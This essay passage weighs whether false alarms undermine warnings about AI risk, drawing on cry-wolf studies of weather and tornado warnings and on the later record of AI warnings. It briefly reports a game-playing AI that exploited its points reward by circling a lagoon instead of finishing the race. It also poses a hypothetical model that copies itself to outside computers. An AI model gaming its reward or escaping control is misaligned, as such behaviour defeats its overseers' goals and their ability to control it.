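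The incentive has much less influence over results that outsiders can check. Anthropic had a strong motive to want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before its stock market listing, but that motive couldn't make an invalid proof pass the independent checks. Risk claims are harder to correct for, because companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate the danger. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful may gain investors, but it may also lose customers, attract regulators and have the statement used against it in court if the product does serious harm. Without knowing which effect is larger, a reader can't tell whether to adjust an executive's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction up or down.

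## False alarms and warnings that are no longer heard

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy keeps falsely shouting that a wolf is attacking his sheep. When a wolf does come, nobody believes him, and it eats the flock. *The Boy Who Cried AI* (Hendershott, 2026) applies the story to people who say AI could cause a catastrophe. Hendershott writes that decades of alarms about the climate, the pandemic and other things have made even sincere warnings sound false.

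Yet she also writes that these people "may be right about the danger". A false alarm could make the next warning less likely to be true, or it could just make people less willing to listen. Only the first is a reason for them to think they are safe. According to Bushfire CRC's *Crying Wolf*, people used to take the fable to mean that sooner or later the boy will be right, though the usual moral now is that he is a liar.

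### Whether the next alarm is true

Suppose the farmers think the boy is equally likely to be an honest lookout, whose alarms are right one time in four, or a prankster, whose alarms are right by luck one time in 100. The chance that his first alarm is true is 13%. After three false alarms, the chance that the next one is true falls to about 8%, and after ten it falls to 2.4%.

False alarms are therefore evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often an honest lookout would be wrong. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf and decide that the boy's probabilities are wrong. But even if 5% is exactly right each time, 13 warnings in a row have about an even chance of passing without a wolf.

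It also matters who raised the earlier alarms. Hendershott lives in a century-old house on the ocean shore, and says Al Gore once assured people that the sea would swallow houses like it. The house is still there, though her flood insurance has become much more expensive. A politician's mistake about the sea is almost no evidence about whether an AI researcher is right, but it can make her less inclined to listen to one.

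### Experiments on listeners

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this loss of credibility in the laboratory and described the results in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened volunteers with an electric shock and gave a series of three warnings that it was coming. In some versions they had three minutes to protect themselves, and most who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. When he cancelled the shock and later threatened it again, people reacted with less fear.

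Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The students tended to answer alarms about as often as the alarms were right. But if a 25% chance of being right is enough reason to answer one alarm, it is enough reason to answer them all, and someone who answers only a random quarter of them will miss three-quarters of the real emergencies.

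*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested how people respond to different rates of false alarms. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night in play money, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile if the chance of a freeze was above 20%. A computer program advised them, and it was more cautious for some groups than for others.

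The figures in the table come from *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), the doctoral thesis that describes the experiment. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Chance of a freeze at which the program advised salting | False alarms | Freezes missed | Cost of always following the advice | Average trust, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 | 2.33 |
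| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 | 2.76 |

Almost two-thirds of the cheapest policy's warnings were false alarms. The students put slightly more trust in the program that gave the fewest false alarms, although following it would have cost them $15,000 more.

Participants also paid less attention to the most cautious program. On a scale where 1.00 means the advice did not change what people did, that program scored 1.05, compared with 1.16 for the one that advised salting at 20%. LeClerc and Joslyn called this a significant cry-wolf effect of moderate size, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

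Reducing false alarms from 64% to 60% made no significant difference. Telling people the chance of a freeze along with the advice worked better, raising the 20% program's score from 1.11 to 1.20. The participants were students with a few real dollars at stake, so the experiment can't show how people would behave if their lives were at risk.

### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the rate varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used this variation to study tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas).

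That study counted casualties but didn't record what people did. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) surveyed residents within a month of a storm. Its results imply that the odds of someone taking shelter were about 39% lower where a county's false-alarm rate was ten percentage points higher. But residents had little idea what the rate was. Asked how frequent false alarms were, 65% chose 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, though more than half the warnings in most areas were false. Either false alarms affected people without their noticing, or something else about those counties explains the difference. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

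*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), the main conflicting study, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's false-alarm rate and whether people said they had acted on a warning. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, while 38% said they would second-guess them. However, people may not do what they say, and the false-alarm rate in their counties averaged about 87%, which leaves little contrast for a study to detect.

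Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that missed tornadoes also lower trust in the weather service, so an agency can't protect its reputation just by issuing fewer warnings. False alarms probably make people somewhat less responsive, but they rarely make everyone stop listening the way the farmers did. LeClerc cites a study in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily before a hurricane would do so again.

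Some people do stop trusting a particular alarm. Nautilus reports that a siren in Carnation, a small American town, has sounded falsely many times. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she thought waiting was "probably not the right decision".

All this research concerns warnings that turn out to be right or wrong within hours. AI warnings come from many people and may take decades to be confirmed or refuted, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

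### How many false alarms are acceptable

A precaution is worth taking when the loss it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that loss, is greater than its cost. In other words:

*chance of the danger > cost of the precaution / size of the loss*

If running up the hill costs the farmers $1 and the flock is worth $100, they should run whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%. At exactly 1%, they would answer an average of 99 false alarms for each true one, spending $100 to save $100. At 5%, they would answer an average of 19, spending $20 to save $100.

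After the boy's ten false alarms, the chance that his next alarm was true was 2.4%. The farmers would have been right to think he was probably lying, but they still should not have stayed at home.

The rule assumes that the precaution is cheap and always works. If it works only some of the time, the loss has to be multiplied by the chance that it works.

| Precaution against a loss of 100 | Chance of danger needed | Most false alarms per true one |
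|---|---|---|
| Costs 1 and always works | 1% | 99 |
| Costs 1 and works half the time | 2% | 49 |
| Costs 10 and always works | 10% | 9 |
| Costs 10 and works half the time | 20% | 4 |

It also leaves out the effect of false alarms on trust. Suppose an agency gives 100 warnings that cover all ten of the dangers to come, but people act on only half of the warnings. On average, it protects them from five dangers. If it gave 30 warnings that covered eight of the dangers, and people acted on 80% of the warnings, it would protect them from an average of 6.4. Allan Mazur, who compared true and false warnings about technology, says that a false warning also wastes money, frightens people needlessly and leaves regulators less able to deal with the next risk.

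These limits matter a great deal for AI, where the loss could be human extinction. Under the rule, even a tiny chance of extinction seems to justify almost any precaution, but someone can just as easily suggest a tiny chance that the precaution itself will lead to disaster, for instance by handing the lead to a less careful developer. The rule is useful only if people can defend the probability and show that the precaution would help. Anthropic's six-week training delay may fail the second test, since forecasters expected it to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

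### The record of AI warnings

Many of the AI companies' best-known warnings had no deadline, so Jones is too quick to complain that none of the companies' warnings has come true. The table sorts some prominent warnings by what they claimed. These are examples, not a full count, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

| Warning | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2014: "something seriously dangerous" could happen | Five years, "10 years at most" | Failed, though he didn't define it |
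| OpenAI, 2019: people could misuse GPT-2 to produce fake news, impersonation and spam | None | Partly borne out, mostly by later models |
| Pause letter, March 2023: society risks losing control of its civilisation to AI | None | Not yet tested |
| Extinction statement, May 2023: AI poses a risk of extinction | None | Not yet tested |
| World Economic Forum, January 2024: misinformation, some of it made with AI, is the gravest global risk | Two years | Mostly failed for elections |
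| Anthropic, April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview is unusually good at hacking | Already true | Partly borne out |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026: AI could kill everyone | End of the decade | Not yet due |

Musk posted his warning as an online comment and soon deleted it. By late 2024 criminals were using AI for fraud, but nothing had happened on the scale he seemed to have in mind. The World Economic Forum's warning was a ranking based on a survey of experts. People did make fake political videos and recordings in 2024, but Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Meta had a reason to understate the problem, though a large effect would have been hard to hide.

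In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but held back the full version because it was worried about misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2024 OpenAI reported that covert propaganda campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its later models, without reaching much of an audience. The 2019 warning, which critics still cite as a false alarm, was therefore right about the kind of misuse but came too early, and OpenAI seems to have overestimated the effect. Researchers lost only a few months' access to one model, so the precaution was reasonable even if harm was unlikely.

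The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter called for developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none of the leading companies did. The letter didn't predict a disaster within six months, so the absence of one didn't refute it. It made one claim that people could check at the time, which was that developers couldn't understand, predict or reliably control their own systems. This was largely true, and developers still can't tell before training a model whether it will be able to break into a browser.

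The extinction statement was a single sentence asking governments to treat the risk as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no date or probability. Humanity's survival in the three and a half years since is consistent with even a quite alarming estimate. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years of the statement, spread evenly over the period, the chance of surviving the first three and a half years was 96%.

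In April 2026 Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at hacking, and gave access only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The warning was about an existing system, so outsiders could check it within weeks. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

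The same month, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Defenders needed the earlier restriction only to give them time to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools, so its ending after two months doesn't show that the danger was exaggerated. If nothing terrible happened because defenders used that time well, the restriction succeeded, but outsiders would see much the same thing after a false alarm.

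An older warning has also come true on a small scale. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle a lagoon endlessly, hitting the same targets while its boat caught fire, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. This confirms that the problem Wiener described is real, but it doesn't show that a more capable system would cause a catastrophe.

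### Failed promises and failed warnings

Jones lists failed promises alongside the warnings. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and Musk said fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten years. Like Simon's missed deadlines, these failures show that people overestimate how quickly they can build things, but they are very weak evidence about how dangerous those things would be.

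Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance of superhuman AI by 2030, and a 10% chance that such a system would cause a catastrophe soon after. The chance of a catastrophe on that schedule is 4%. If the researcher's earlier dates have all been too early, a reader might cut the 40% to 20%, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe on that schedule to 2%. But the missed dates give no reason to change the 10%. If superhuman AI is 90% likely to arrive eventually, the chance of a catastrophe is still 9%.

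A warning of danger fails when the capability arrives and the harm doesn't follow. The warning about elections is a fairly clear example, because the tools existed, the elections took place and the effect was small. Simon's prediction of a computer chess champion came true later than he said it would, but it wasn't a failed warning, because he never predicted any harm.

Failed promises do count against any warning that gives a date, such as Coxon's. They also count against a warning when the danger depends on a product working as its seller says, as with the emotion-reading software. And if one person reached both a promise and a warning by the same faulty reasoning, the promise's failure is a reason to doubt the warning.

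A failed promise can also make a warning more credible. If a company says its safeguards will stop people from using its model to write malware, and the safeguards fail, that is evidence for the warning that the company couldn't control the model.

### Warnings that people can check

Coxon said that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and if it doesn't, he can still say that it could have. A warning needs a definite event, a date, a probability and somebody independent to judge the result before it can be checked. The versions on the right are invented.

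| Usual form | Checkable form |
|---|---|
| AI will soon be able to hack anything | There is a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 an outside evaluator will report that a freely downloadable model broke into a fully updated browser without help |
| We could lose control of AI | There is a 10% chance that by the end of 2028 a developer will confirm that a model copied itself to outside computers and kept running for a week |
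| This model is too dangerous to release | We will release this model in six months unless outside testers find that it helps attackers more than existing models do |

Even forecasts of unlikely events can be checked if someone makes enough of them. If a forecaster gives 20 events a 10% chance each, there is a 12% chance that none will happen. With 40 events, that chance falls to about 1.5%, so if none of the 40 happened, the forecaster was probably exaggerating the risk. This check works only if the events are reasonably independent and people survive them. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction this way, but people who forecast extinction can say which smaller events they expect first, and how far they will lower their estimate if those don't happen.

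Giving a probability can discourage worthwhile precautions. In another of LeClerc's experiments, students who saw that the chance of a freeze was about 20% salted the roads less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast, even though salting was worth the money. Someone who says there is a 5% chance of disaster should therefore also say what to do about it and why 5% is enough to justify doing it.

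Explaining false alarms may also help. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says openness from agencies can reduce scepticism and increase trust in the message and its source. People already distinguish between kinds of false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked what the term meant, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, and 35% described a warning given without good cause. A company that restricts a model could help the public judge whether its warning was reasonable by publishing its evidence at the time, and by later reporting what misuse it found, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.
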